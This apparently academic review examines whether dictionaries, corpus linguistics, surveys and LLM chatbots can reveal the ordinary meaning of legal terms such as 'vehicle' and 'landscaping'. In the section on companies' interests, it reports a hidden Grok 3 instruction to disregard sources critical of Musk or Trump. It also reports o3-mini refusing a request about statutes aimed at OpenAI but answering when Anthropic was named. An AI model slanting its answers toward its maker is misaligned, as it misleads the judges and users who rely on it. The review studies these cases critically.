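Frequency has a similar weakness when used to choose between a narrow and a broad reading. Suppose "vehicle" means any machine for carrying people, and most such machines in the news are cars. The concordance lines would then look much the same as if the word meant only "car". The count shows which vehicles people write about, but a court needs other evidence to tell whether they would call other such machines vehicles.

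### Tobia's experiments

Tobia tested how far these methods mislead the people who use them. In his first experiment, he recruited 206 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them at random into three groups. One group used their own understanding to say whether each of ten things, such as a car, a bicycle or an airplane, was a vehicle. Another group saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", and the third saw its common collocates and nine concordance lines. Tobia hid the word from these last two groups by replacing it with an invented one, "ailac", so they had to answer questions such as "Is a car an ailac?" from the evidence alone.

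Participants given a dictionary definition mostly gave the same answers as people using their own understanding of the word. Participants given corpus data applied the word too narrowly. Only half of them counted a bus as an "ailac", the made-up word that stood in for "vehicle", and most excluded bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most people call vehicles.

Tobia then repeated the test with 25 items and more expert participants. He emailed about 700 American judges, of whom 96 took part, and recruited 232 law students and 201 members of the public. He added items such as roller skates and crutches, which might fit a broad definition of a vehicle even though few people would call them one.

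All the judges who relied on their own understanding said that a bus is a vehicle, compared with 68 percent of those using the corpus evidence. For a horse-drawn carriage, the figures were about 83 and 25 percent. Judges using the dictionary erred in the other direction, with 32 percent counting a pair of crutches as a vehicle, compared with 8 percent of those relying on their own understanding. People were split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, but nearly every judge with the dictionary said yes and nearly every judge with the corpus evidence said no. The 96 judges were divided into three groups, so each percentage is based on only a few dozen answers. But law students and the public showed much the same pattern, so legal training seems to make little difference.

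In the last experiment, 2,835 people each answered questions about one of ten words, including "carry", "interpreter", "weapon" and "furniture". Tobia used a different corpus and different definitions, and the results of the dictionary and corpus methods again differed from people's own judgments.

He also worked out how often someone relying only on a dictionary or corpus evidence would go wrong. If at least half the people using their own understanding called something a vehicle, he treated it as one. By that standard, the 32 percent of people using corpus evidence who said a bus wasn't a vehicle were wrong. Averaged over all the items, the error rates were mostly between 20 and 35 percent, but they reached 80 percent or more on the hardest items. He concluded that neither dictionaries nor corpus evidence reliably show what people understand by a word. He didn't claim that courts go wrong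 this often, since judges usually have other evidence too.

The more accurate method depended on how many speakers must agree before a meaning counts as ordinary. When Tobia raised the threshold from 50 to 90 percent, the judges' average error with the corpus evidence fell from 30 to 21 percent, while their error with the dictionary rose from 30 to 51 percent. A strict threshold removes the borderline cases, which favours the corpus because it is the narrower method. This fits his finding that answers based on the corpus tracked how typical a vehicle people thought each thing was (a correlation of 0.93), while answers based on the dictionary tracked whether it was "technically" a vehicle (0.95). A court would therefore have to decide what it means by "ordinary" before it could say which tool is more accurate.

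### The corpus linguists' reply

In *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), Lee and Mouritsen argue that Tobia tested a poor imitation of their method. They start with a word's dictionary senses and their own knowledge of it, then read 100 corpus lines. Tobia hid the word and gave people only nine lines. Someone who sees only a list of car-related terms and a few sentences about driving will naturally picture a car. Lee and Mouritsen also object that he gave the dictionary group only broad definitions, although dictionaries also list a narrower sense of "vehicle".

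The complaint about the nine lines is fair, and more lines might have helped people recognise a bus. Hiding the word is easier to defend. If people had known that an ailac was a vehicle, Tobia couldn't have told whether their answers came from the evidence or from their own knowledge of English. Lee and Mouritsen reply that a judge is supposed to use both. But they promote corpora as a check on judges' intuitions, and a corpus is a weaker check if the judge needs those same intuitions to read it correctly.

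They also deny committing the Nonappearance Fallacy. They found no golf carts in their corpus either, but said at the time that this did not settle whether a golf cart is a vehicle. Their 2021 article gives the example of a cement mixer, which may never appear in a corpus as a "vehicle" but surely is one, because it has a steering wheel, a motor, wheels and seats, and drives on public roads. They now propose using a corpus to work out the criteria for being a vehicle and then checking whether the disputed object meets them.

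This deals with the cement mixer, but it leaves much of the decision about the golf cart to the judge. A golf cart qualifies as a vehicle if the criteria are a steering wheel, a motor, wheels and seats. It may not qualify if they include normal use on roads or registration with the state. Lee and Mouritsen accept that either list is possible. The concordance lines don't identify which features are essential, so the judge has to choose.

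Lee and Mouritsen also argue that Tobia should not have treated survey answers as the truth. Linguists have long distrusted people's reports about their own language, partly because of what William Labov called the observer's paradox. Researchers want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but can find out only by observing. Newspaper writers, by contrast, did not know that a linguist would study their sentences. Lee and Mouritsen add that Tobia did not tell respondents which kind of ordinary meaning he was asking about or give them a context, such as an insurance policy or a park sign.

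Labov's paradox matters most in studies of how people speak. Courts usually want to know how people understand what they read, and answering a question about a word seems closer to that than writing a news story does. Tobia's data also give some idea of what his respondents had in mind, since their yes-or-no answers almost exactly matched other people's ratings of what is "technically" a vehicle. The lack of context is a more serious problem, because it makes his figures weak evidence about any particular rule.

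### Surveys, and readers who expect legal meanings

A survey can supply the missing context by showing people the whole rule and the disputed facts. It also reveals disagreement that a definition or a single chatbot answer would not show. The even split over the canoe suggests that "vehicle" may have no settled ordinary meaning on that point. American courts already accept surveys in trademark cases to help establish whether consumers confuse two brands, and the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz have proposed using them to interpret contracts.

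Giving respondents more context can bias their answers. Lee and Mouritsen point out that people who learn that a question is about insurance coverage may side with the policyholder, whatever they think the words mean. A court also has to decide how large a majority is enough, and scholars have suggested figures such as 60 or 67 percent. Surveys are also expensive, which is one reason for the interest in using a model to simulate respondents. In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) did this with GPT-4o and Tobia's survey.

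Readers also may not expect a law to use words in their everyday sense. Words such as "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal" have both an everyday and a legal meaning. Textualists often assume that the public reads them in the everyday sense, and defend ordinary meaning as faithful to ordinary people. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) tested that assumption in a series of studies with Americans and found that laypeople often take laws to communicate legal meanings. Participants credited legal experts with knowing what legal terms mean and deferred to their interpretations. Participants' answers depended both on whether a term appeared in a law and on whether it was the kind of term that has a legal meaning.

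The choice between a word's technical and ordinary meanings can decide a case. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett's majority opinion treated "access" to a computer as a technical term. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the ordinary meaning should prevail and that it led to the opposite result.

This finding makes it harder to use surveys as a standard for judging other methods. Someone might sincerely say what "access" means in conversation but expect it to mean something else in a criminal statute. A survey could ask about the statute instead, but a respondent might then reasonably answer that the word means whatever lawyers say it means. That answer would accurately report how the person reads the law, but it wouldn't help a judge decide what the law means. Similarly, a chatbot that mixes legal and everyday definitions may be answering the wrong question, or it may be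 doing roughly what many readers do.

### Lee and Egbert on chatbots and corpora

When Newsom suggested that models might have advantages over corpora, Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert disagreed. They argued their case in "Artificial Meaning?", an article in the Florida Law Review, and in blog posts such as *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* on The Volokh Conspiracy. Their basic objection is that a chatbot gives a conclusion about how a word is used without showing any actual uses. When Newsom asked about landscaping, he received a definition and some examples, but no sentences in which anyone had used the word.

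Lee and Egbert say that corpus tools produce "transparent, replicable evidence" of how the public uses a word. Another researcher can run the same search in the same corpus, get the same lines, and dispute how any line was coded. They argue that chatbots are too inconsistent and too easy to manipulate to be reliable evidence, and they support this view with experiments on ChatGPT.

Corpora may also be better than language models for generalising. *Judging Ordinary Meaning* describes a corpus as a collection of texts meant to represent a domain of language, such as American news writing. Because compilers document its contents, a reader can judge which speakers the results apply to. A model's training data cover far more kinds of writing, but users usually don't know the proportions, so the extra text doesn't help a court determine whose usage an answer reflects.

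Developers could meet the objection about replicability most easily. A court could keep a copy of one model, fix its settings, and rerun the same question years later. Gries warns that answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero, because of how computers round numbers and divide up calculations, but this seems a smaller obstacle than companies replacing their models. The objection about transparency is harder to meet, because even a model that always gave the same answer wouldn't show which examples of usage led to it.

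In *Corpus Linguistics, LLM AIs, and the Future of Ordinary Meaning*, Lee and Egbert also ran corpus searches on Newsom's own example, looking at how people commonly use "landscaping" and whether they commonly use it when writing about installing in-ground trampolines. These searches have the transparency that Newsom's chats lacked, but the trampoline search faces the problem of missing examples. Few people write about in-ground trampolines, and those who do will probably call the job installing a trampoline, even if they would agree that it counts as landscaping. The chatbot at least answered this question, though there was no way to check its answer. Lee and Egbert don't reject language models altogether, but expect them to assist corpus analysis in future.

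### Gries's combination of the two

Gries proposes one way of doing that in his 2026 article in the Journal of Institutional and Theoretical Economics. He describes the features of a typical vehicle and measures how well each candidate fits them. This avoids counting examples, which he wants to do for the reasons that the shark and the blue pitta illustrate. He thinks chatbots can help suggest the features, but he does the measuring with an older, simpler kind of language model that gives the same result every time.

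The important features are those with high **cue validity**, which is roughly the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has the feature. Suppose all of 100 birds and 2 of 100 other animals have beaks. An animal with a beak then has a 100 in 102 chance of being a bird, so a beak is an excellent cue. Gries explained this idea to two chatbots, Perplexity and DeepSeek, and asked them for the typical features of a vehicle. Both put transporting things first and also mentioned a means of moving and a human operator. Perplexity named a car as the prototype. DeepSeek offered cars, motorcycles and, more surprisingly, delivery drones.

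Gries measured the similarity of words using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Software adjusts the numbers so that words appearing in similar surroundings get similar lists. He used a ready-made set called GloVe, based on 840 billion words and other tokens of web text. It has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

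Gries averaged the embeddings for "vehicle", "vehicles" and their capitalised forms. He made a similar average for each feature from a few related words, such as "motor" and "engine", and used its similarity to "vehicle" as the feature's weight. Enclosed space scored 0.53, transport and motor 0.50 each, operability 0.40 and mobility device 0.35. Courage, which he included as a check, scored about zero. He then made an embedding for each candidate, such as a car or a table, and measured its similarity to every feature. The candidate's final score was the weighted average of those similarities.

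Cars and trucks scored highest, at 0.51 and 0.50. Boats and planes scored 0.44, buses 0.41, bikes 0.38, scooters 0.35 and forklifts 0.30. Tables scored 0.26, gloves 0.21 and roaches 0.06. Gries found this encouraging because the likely vehicles scored highest and the things nobody would call vehicles scored lowest.

The ranking is sensible overall, but it doesn't show where the category of vehicles ends. The gap between a forklift and a table is smaller than the gap between a truck and a boat, so a court would have to choose the cut-off. Some of the order also looks wrong. Planes scored higher than buses, but in Tobia's study, all the judges who relied on their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, and fewer than three quarters of them called an airplane one. This may be because GloVe gives each word form a single list of numbers that combines all its senses, which for "bus" include the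 part of a computer.

Gries also used the method to estimate how far a Segway, the two-wheeled electric scooter, would have counted as a vehicle in the American English of the 1950s. He built new embeddings from texts of that decade and used them to weight the features. Since the Segway did not yet exist and no writer of the time had mentioned it, he entered its features by hand, giving it 0.67 for enclosed space and the maximum of 1 for operability, motor, mobility and transport. It scored 0.92, just below a forklift at 0.95 and far above a table at 0.12.

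That result depends almost entirely on the numbers Gries typed in. With those numbers, a Segway would have scored between 0.67 and 1 whatever weights the 1950s texts had given the five real features. Gries says he chose his numbers by intuition only to demonstrate the idea, and that a court could take the values from a statute or a survey instead. His method is inexpensive, open to inspection and exactly repeatable, so it avoids much of what Lee and Egbert criticize in chatbots. But he didn't compare its scores with people's judgments, and he lists such validation as a next step.

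## Whether training gives a model knowledge of usage that it can report

Newsom's main argument for consulting chatbots is that they have learned from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so their answers can show a judge how people use words. This works only if the training text reflects ordinary usage, the later stages of training preserve what the model learned from that text, and the model can report it when asked. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The third can fail even in people, since someone from Alabama might regularly call a knitted cap a toboggan and still answer "a kind of sled" when asked what the word means.

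### Whose English the training text contains

Most of the text that models learn from is English, and most of it comes from the web. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English accounts for about 50 to 60 percent of the web, but made up about 93 percent of the training text for GPT-3 and 90 percent for Meta's Llama 2. To find out which kind of English models learn, Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary, and counted them in six public collections of pretraining text. American forms were more common in all six, with shares of 73 percent (in Wikipedia) to 87 percent (in a collection of books) for spelling and 61 to 75 percent for vocabulary. Finished models showed the same skew. All ten that they tested gave lower probabilities, on average, to British versions of a text than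 to matching American ones.

This may matter little to an American judge reading an American statute. It matters more in countries such as India, Nigeria and Australia, where British conventions took hold in schools, government and law. But Nayeem and Rafiei counted forms, not meanings, so their figures don't show how a model treats a word that means different things in Britain and America. For example, British readers would take a rule against cycling on the pavement to cover the path beside the road, while American readers would usually take it to cover the road surface.

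Some varieties of English within the United States hardly appear in pretraining data. One is African American Language, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks something he does regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over 12 public pretraining collections. It labelled between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents as African American Language in most of them, and 0.0009 percent in one that keeps only educational text.

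Those counts leave out documents that are mostly in standard English with a few features of the other variety. They also include much text that doesn't reflect how people speak. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked from C4, a widely used web collection, and found identifiable features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the text that looked genuine was hip hop lyrics or posts by companies' social media accounts, which are poor guides to how people talk at home or interpret a lease.

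Newsom worried about people who write little online, but filtering can also remove text by people who write a lot. Developers run automatic filters over web text to discard what is offensive, badly written or in the wrong language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. C4's list of banned words alone reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature they measured. Developers choose text largely to raise scores on benchmarks, some of which come from academic exams, and have little reason to match the way a population talks.

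Some training text isn't ordinary human writing. Waldon and colleagues point out that web collections contain large amounts of computer code, and that training on code changes how models handle language in sometimes unpredictable ways. The web also contains a growing amount of text written by earlier models, and some developers deliberately add machine-written text because they may run out of human writing. Nobody outside the companies can check how much of the training text for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is code or machine-written. The effect of machine-written text on word meanings could be circular. If contractors filled their websites with a chatbot's description of landscaping, the next model would learn from it as though it were the contractors' own usage.

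### What instruction and preference tuning add

Waldon and colleagues identify four "myths" that they think make chatbots look like better evidence than they are. The myths are that the training data reflect natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can accurately summarise the patterns in their data, and that chatbots are less biased than dictionaries and other traditional tools. Waldon and colleagues object to the first myth partly because web text is skewed. They also argue that even if the pretraining text were perfectly representative, developers would then train the model on text that isn't everyday language.

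One public set of instruction-tuning examples, from the AI company Hugging Face, includes the question of whether the United States uses Celsius or Fahrenheit, paired with a one-sentence answer. Researchers write such pairs by hand or generate them from templates, and most have no surrounding conversation. Researchers on one early project made their pairs from 62 existing datasets, many of which other researchers had built for tasks such as translating or summarising.

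Some of the pairs are about language, and a few of these are wrong. In one, the prompt is a request for alternatives to "expected" in the phrase "what we have expected". The reply includes "what we have anticipated", which is fine, but also "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed", which are ungrammatical.

Preference tuning can reward similar mistakes. In Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, people scored a model's replies from 0 to 4 on qualities including helpfulness and correctness. When a prompt asked for words that rhyme with "flung", the model produced "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung". Only "stung" rhymes, but raters gave the reply a 3 for helpfulness and a 2 for correctness. This happened despite fairly careful checks. Nvidia employed 200 raters in the United States, screened them for their English and had at least two people review each rating.

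The rhyming example is weak evidence on its own. The answer was one-quarter right and received a 2 for correctness, which is half marks, so the score was generous but not an endorsement. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they found a limited number of bad examples in two public datasets, and they did not measure how such examples affect a model's answers about ordinary meaning. They cite the law professor Jonathan Choi, who compared models before and after this later training and found that its effect depended on the question and the family of models. The list of qualities that Nvidia's raters scored is perhaps stronger evidence than the rhymes, because it includes correctness but not whether a reply matches the way most people use a word.

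Curl, Henderson and colleagues argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (2025) that this later training distorts usage much more than the choice of web text does. A fairly small group of academics, industry researchers and foreign data workers produces most of the material, and other models produce a growing share. Their example is the word "delve", which ChatGPT uses far more often than the average American does. They trace this to workers in Nigeria and Kenya who supplied much of the data for ChatGPT's later training, since the word is more common in business and formal English there.

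Public datasets, by contrast, favor American English. Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 that developers use after pretraining and found that 76 percent of the regional forms were American. In the datasets for preferences, rewards and safety, the figure was 81 percent. Both accounts could be right, since OpenAI's own data are private and may differ. Even if a chatbot overuses "delve", it may still define the word exactly as an American would.

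### Companies with an interest in the answer

Curl and colleagues are most concerned about who controls the training. The company that makes a chatbot decides what values to train into it, and can steer its answers with hidden instructions or block some answers. Anthropic, for instance, trained an early assistant on a list of principles it chose from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and the rules of other AI companies. Anthropic published its list, but outsiders usually can't confirm what a company has done.

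Curl and colleagues also give less benign examples. Users discovered that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had added it without asking and that the company had removed it. Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing laws that might inspire a statute aimed narrowly at big technology companies like OpenAI. The model refused, but when they named Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. They fear that a company could just as easily train a model to read contracts and statutes in the company's favour without anyone being able to tell.

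None of these cases involves the definition of a word, and one model's refusal is weak evidence of self-interest. The concern that such a bias would be hard to detect is stronger. A model that slightly favoured its maker's reading of a contract would still give fluent, reasonable answers, and a judge would have nothing to compare them with. Consulting models from several companies, as Newsom suggests, would help expose a bias peculiar to one of them, but it would help less where the companies share an interest, for example in what counts as a "copy" under copyright law.

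Private companies publish dictionaries as well as chatbots, but Curl and colleagues argue that a judge is likely to defer more to a chatbot because it will say whether a word covers the facts of the case, while a dictionary only defines the word. A printed definition also stays the same after someone files a lawsuit. Waldon and colleagues reject the myth that chatbots are less biased than older tools, and add that when they wrote, ChatGPT drew by default on a user's earlier conversations. Two judges who typed the same question could therefore have been giving the model different text to continue.

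### Using a word and describing it

A model with ideal training data would still have to turn what it had learned into a statement. People often can't do this for their own language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos 2026) gives the example of five-year-olds, who form plurals correctly but wouldn't understand the sentence "5-year-old children can productively form regular plurals of nouns". Linguists call statements about language metalanguage. "Landscaping means altering the features of an area of land" is metalanguage because it describes the word "landscaping", whereas "We do landscaping and snow removal" only uses it. Newsom was asking for metalanguage when he asked for a word's ordinary meaning.

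The training text contains both sentences that use words and sentences about how words are used. Waldon and colleagues argue that a model can learn to answer questions about words by imitating dictionaries, textbooks and forums for people learning English, without drawing on how people use the words. The quality of this material varies. On one forum, a user advised that "any" should always come before a singular noun, but "I have not eaten any blueberries" is correct. If chatbots answer in this way, a judge who asks about "landscaping" gets a blend of what people have written about the word. That would be consistent with the phrase from Wikipedia that appeared in both definitions Newsom received. But Waldon and colleagues say it is still unknown how such text affects a model's answers.

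They also describe how a model's answers could differ from its learned usage. A model might give a very low probability to the words "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment", because people seldom write such phrases, and still answer yes when asked whether installing such equipment counts as landscaping. This case is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for the same kind of gap in grammar, where right answers are easier to agree on.

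A language model's predictions show some of what it has learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can measure those two probabilities directly, or put the same words in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would give the same result.

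In tests published in 2023, language models' answers to questions about language did not always match the probabilities the models assigned to words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two in six models, the newest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. Some tests asked for the last word of a sentence. Others offered a choice between two sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", or "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct probabilities nearly always gave better results. The answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the task became less like word prediction, and asking for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" is very unlike word prediction.

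Hu and Levy used this result mainly to defend language models against linguists who had asked the models about grammar and concluded that they lacked knowledge of it. A model that answers badly may have learned more than its answer suggests, but a judge using an ordinary chat window sees only the answer. Even researchers were losing access to the probabilities. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain them freely from one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted the paper.

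Part of this finding has since been reversed in larger models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models, the largest with 405 billion weights, on 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality. Both methods were accurate, and for models with at least 70 billion weights, asking the model worked better than comparing probabilities. But the two methods agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25), so a model's answers and its probabilities tended to be wrong on different sentences.

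The researchers then tested whether a model's answers draw on its own predictions. If so, the answers should match its probabilities better than another model's. Models with similar training will resemble each other anyway, so the fairest comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as the same one retrained from a different random start. The answers matched that model's probabilities about as well as the original model's own. A second experiment, on word prediction, used text ranging from recent news to random strings of words and gave the same result. Song and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge they can state when asked, but that it is separate from the knowledge they use to produce text.

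*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a slightly earlier study, was more favourable. It trained models to predict facts about their own responses, such as the second character of an answer they would give. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model did after training on the same facts. Song and colleagues suggest that the special training, or differences between the models, may explain this. Self-prediction also tended to fail when the response was long, as most chatbot definitions are. But Song and colleagues allow that larger commercial models, which they couldn't examine, might do better than the ones they tested.

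These results weaken Newsom's argument more than the answers he got. If a chatbot's definition is not a report of the usage patterns it learned, then the amount of training text is a poor reason to trust the definition. But a court needs only a correct statement about how people understand a word, and a model may be able to give one even if it can't introspect. The larger models in this research gave mostly correct answers about grammar and showed no sign of introspection.

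A court also can't avoid the effects of later training by using the pretrained model instead. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on what these systems mean for linguistics, notes that pretrained models seem unable to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, even though their probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This may be too strong, because every model that Song and colleagues questioned beat chance, including some that had only been pretrained. Still, a pretrained model is awkward to question, and the tuning that makes it answer readily might also distort its knowledge of usage.

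### Models that analyse language well

Waldon and colleagues call chatbots "pseudo-linguists" and doubt that they can reason their way to original observations about language. Evidence from a model that works through a problem before answering suggests otherwise. In the 2025 version of *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) gave four models tasks from university linguistics courses. They made up the sentences and languages themselves so that no model could have memorised the solutions. Three graduate students marked the answers.

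One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or another woman expelled. OpenAI's o1 drew a correct diagram of the grammar for each reading, and the other three models did not. On sentences such as "When do you think she will arrive?", where a word has moved from its usual position, o1's diagrams were right 93 percent of the time, and no other model got above 27 percent. For the invented languages, each model was given 40 made-up words and had to find a rule governing their sounds, for example that consonants like "f" and "s" double between vowels. In 63 percent of cases, o1 correctly stated where the rule applied, while the others did so in less than 14 percent.

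These scores are hard to explain as imitation of forum posts. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are best read as a minimum. But the tasks concern grammar and sounds, not the meanings of words, and in the sound puzzles all the evidence was in the question. The evidence about "landscaping" is scattered through the training text, which a model cannot reread when it answers. A judge could instead paste in a few hundred corpus lines and ask the model to sort them by sense. This would use the skill that Beguš and colleagues measured, and somebody else could check the sorting.

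Stating facts about a language from memory is a different skill, and models have done less well at it. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a reference atlas of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns in a given language. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, got 37 percent right, which was better than random guessing but no better than always choosing the most common answer to each question. Models did better on languages with a larger presence online, and the size of a language's Wikipedia predicted accuracy better than its location or family did.

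The low overall score is weak evidence about how models handle questions in English, because English has the largest online presence of any language. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The pattern of errors is more relevant, since the models seemed to have learned what languages have in common but to miss what is particular to one. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about "toboggan". A judge should probably expect the same with other words that have a local or minority meaning people rarely write down.

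### Meanings at earlier dates

All of this is harder when the law is old. Waldon and colleagues warn that a model may have trained on plenty of text from 1791 and still not draw on it when asked what a word meant then. A chatbot will also describe the usage of a period from which it has no text, and the reply may read just as smoothly. It could be repeating what later historians, judges or campaigners have claimed about the word.

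### Accurate answers from skewed data

The faults in the training data do not prove that a chatbot's answers are wrong. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge, against their own criticism, that the later training may simply teach a model to present a robust knowledge of English as a helpful answer. Despite the skew in the pretraining text, a model that has learned to tell varieties of English apart may be able to answer for the right one if the question makes clear which it is. Nayeem and Rafiei found some support for this. When they asked models to write in British English, the output shifted towards British forms, although the American default did not always disappear.

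How much the skew matters also depends on the word. If Black and white Americans, or people in Boston and Birmingham, agree about what a word covers, as they may well do with "landscaping", it makes no difference whose writing the model learned from. It matters a lot if they disagree, as they may about "toboggan". Counting the documents in a training set can't show whether people disagree about the word a court has to interpret.

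The only way to find out whether models can report usage accurately is to ask models and people the same questions and compare their answers. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that leading models have so far shown some correlation with human judgments but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. The comparison has to include speakers whose writing is scarce in the training data. A national survey of Americans could make ChatGPT's answer about the toboggan look accurate, even if most people in Alabama would have said it was a hat.

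## Repeating, rewording and leading the question

Anyone comparing a chatbot's answer with what people say must first choose which of its answers to use. In *Snell*, Newsom reported one answer from each chatbot to one wording of his trampoline question. Researchers have since kept the word and the facts the same while repeating the question, rewording it or hinting at an answer. Most used models from 2024 or earlier, so the kinds of change they found matter more than the exact figures.

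### One hundred answers about the trampoline

Lee and Egbert, who prefer corpora to chatbots, asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times and described the results in *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?* on The Volokh Conspiracy. ChatGPT answered with some version of "yes" 68 times. It answered 18 times, in effect, that the work isn't landscaping in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could be landscaping under certain conditions.

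With those shares, two judges who each asked once would get the same kind of answer only about half the time (0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14² ≈ 0.51). Newsom got a yes, the most likely result, but on these figures he had about a one-in-three chance of getting something else.

How much the answers disagree depends on how they are sorted. Lee and Egbert's blog post treats the group of 18 as essentially "no". Their article, as Waldon and colleagues quote it, labels the same group "Could be, but not the traditional sense of 'landscaping'". By that label, practically all 100 answers accept that the word can cover a trampoline, and they differ over whether it normally does. Newsom asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?", without specifying whether he meant everything the word can properly cover or only typical examples. Chance may have decided which of these questions ChatGPT answered.

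Each randomly picked token becomes part of the text the model continues, so an early pick can change everything after it. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by the law professors James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, demonstrates this with both of Newsom's questions. They asked GPT-3.5 for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then asked about the trampoline. It answered that installing one "is not typically considered landscaping", the opposite of Newsom's result.

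Grimmelmann and colleagues then examined how the wording of the first answer affected the second. When the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers about the trampoline fell by about 30 percent. When the definition's examples included two man-made features, such as fences and paths, the ratio rose by about 40 percent. The rise makes some sense, because a definition that includes man-made features leaves more room for a trampoline, but the fall is harder to defend, since repeating "ordinary meaning" adds nothing to the definition. Opening a new chat for every question, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, prevents earlier answers from affecting later ones.

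### What fixing the seed cures

A computer generates its random picks from a starting number called a **seed**. If someone runs the same model again with the same prompt, settings and seed, the picks, and therefore the answer, should be the same. Waldon and colleagues fixed the seed in their tests so that others could reproduce them exactly. Newsom's opinions are weaker in this respect, because although he printed his prompts, a reader who types them into ChatGPT has no access to the seed or the temperature that produced his answers.

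A fixed seed makes an answer repeatable, but no more representative of the answers the model could have given. Suppose each of Lee and Egbert's 100 answers had its own seed. A court that always used the same seed would get yes every time with 68 of the seeds, and something else every time with the other 32. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue more broadly that picking a model and its settings arbitrarily gives repeatable results, but that each arbitrary choice makes it harder to justify treating the result as a measure of meaning. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar drawback, because it hides how close the alternatives were in probability.

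Reporting the whole spread of answers is a better remedy. A researcher can estimate the spread by asking many times, as Lee and Egbert did, or read it from the model's token probabilities where the company makes them available. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, took log-probabilities from GPT-4 Turbo. A log-probability of −0.39, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.68. Token probabilities show how likely the model is to give an answer, without sampling noise, but only for one wording of the question.

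### A casual version of Newsom's questions

Grimmelmann and colleagues also ran Newsom's two questions 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5. They then did the same with a casual rewording, "whats landscaping mean?" followed by "is installing a in-ground trampoline landscaping?" The answers about the trampoline were as follows.

| Wording | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's questions | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
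| Casual version | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points or less, so chance cannot explain the jump in "no" answers. But the casual version drops the word "ordinary", the quotation marks around "landscaping" and the correct grammar all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

A policyholder who typed the casual version would think she was asking the same question as the judge. Newsom hoped that chatbots would make interpretation more democratic because ordinary people could query them too. But in this test, people who write informally would have been much more likely to get a "no" than a judge who writes carefully.

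The two teams' counts also differ greatly. With Newsom's own wording, Lee and Egbert got 68 percent yes and Grimmelmann and colleagues got 12 percent. They probably used different models, and they may have classified answers differently, since one such as "can be considered landscaping" could count as "yes" or "maybe". If a court read only one of these studies, its view of how firmly the model answers yes would depend greatly on which one it read.

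Some sensitivity to style is deliberate. *Generative Misinterpretation* points out that companies design chatbots to pick up on subtle cues in what users write, because users prefer replies that suit them. A formal question tends to get a formal reply, which is useful for drafting a letter. It becomes a problem when the reply is supposed to measure a word's ordinary meaning, which doesn't depend on who is asking.

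### Contract disputes and 20 paraphrases

The most careful early case for consulting models came from contract law. In *Generative Interpretation*, the article Newsom relied on in *Snell*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) tried models on disputes from real cases. They propose giving a model the disputed contract, often the whole text, and asking one narrow question about it, which provides far more context than Newsom's chatbots had. They argue that this could give courts with little time and money a cheap and fairly predictable way to estimate what a clause means.

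They measured the models' answers in four ways. For an insurance policy, they asked ChatGPT whether most policyholders would expect it to cover a burglary, and told it to state its confidence, which it gave as "90%". For a prenuptial agreement, they read the model's token probabilities. For a promissory note, they asked three chatbots, 100 times each, to rate out of 100 the claim that the wording could reasonably allow early repayment. The ratings averaged about 41. Finally, they asked a yes-or-no question about a contract in 20 different wordings and counted the answers.

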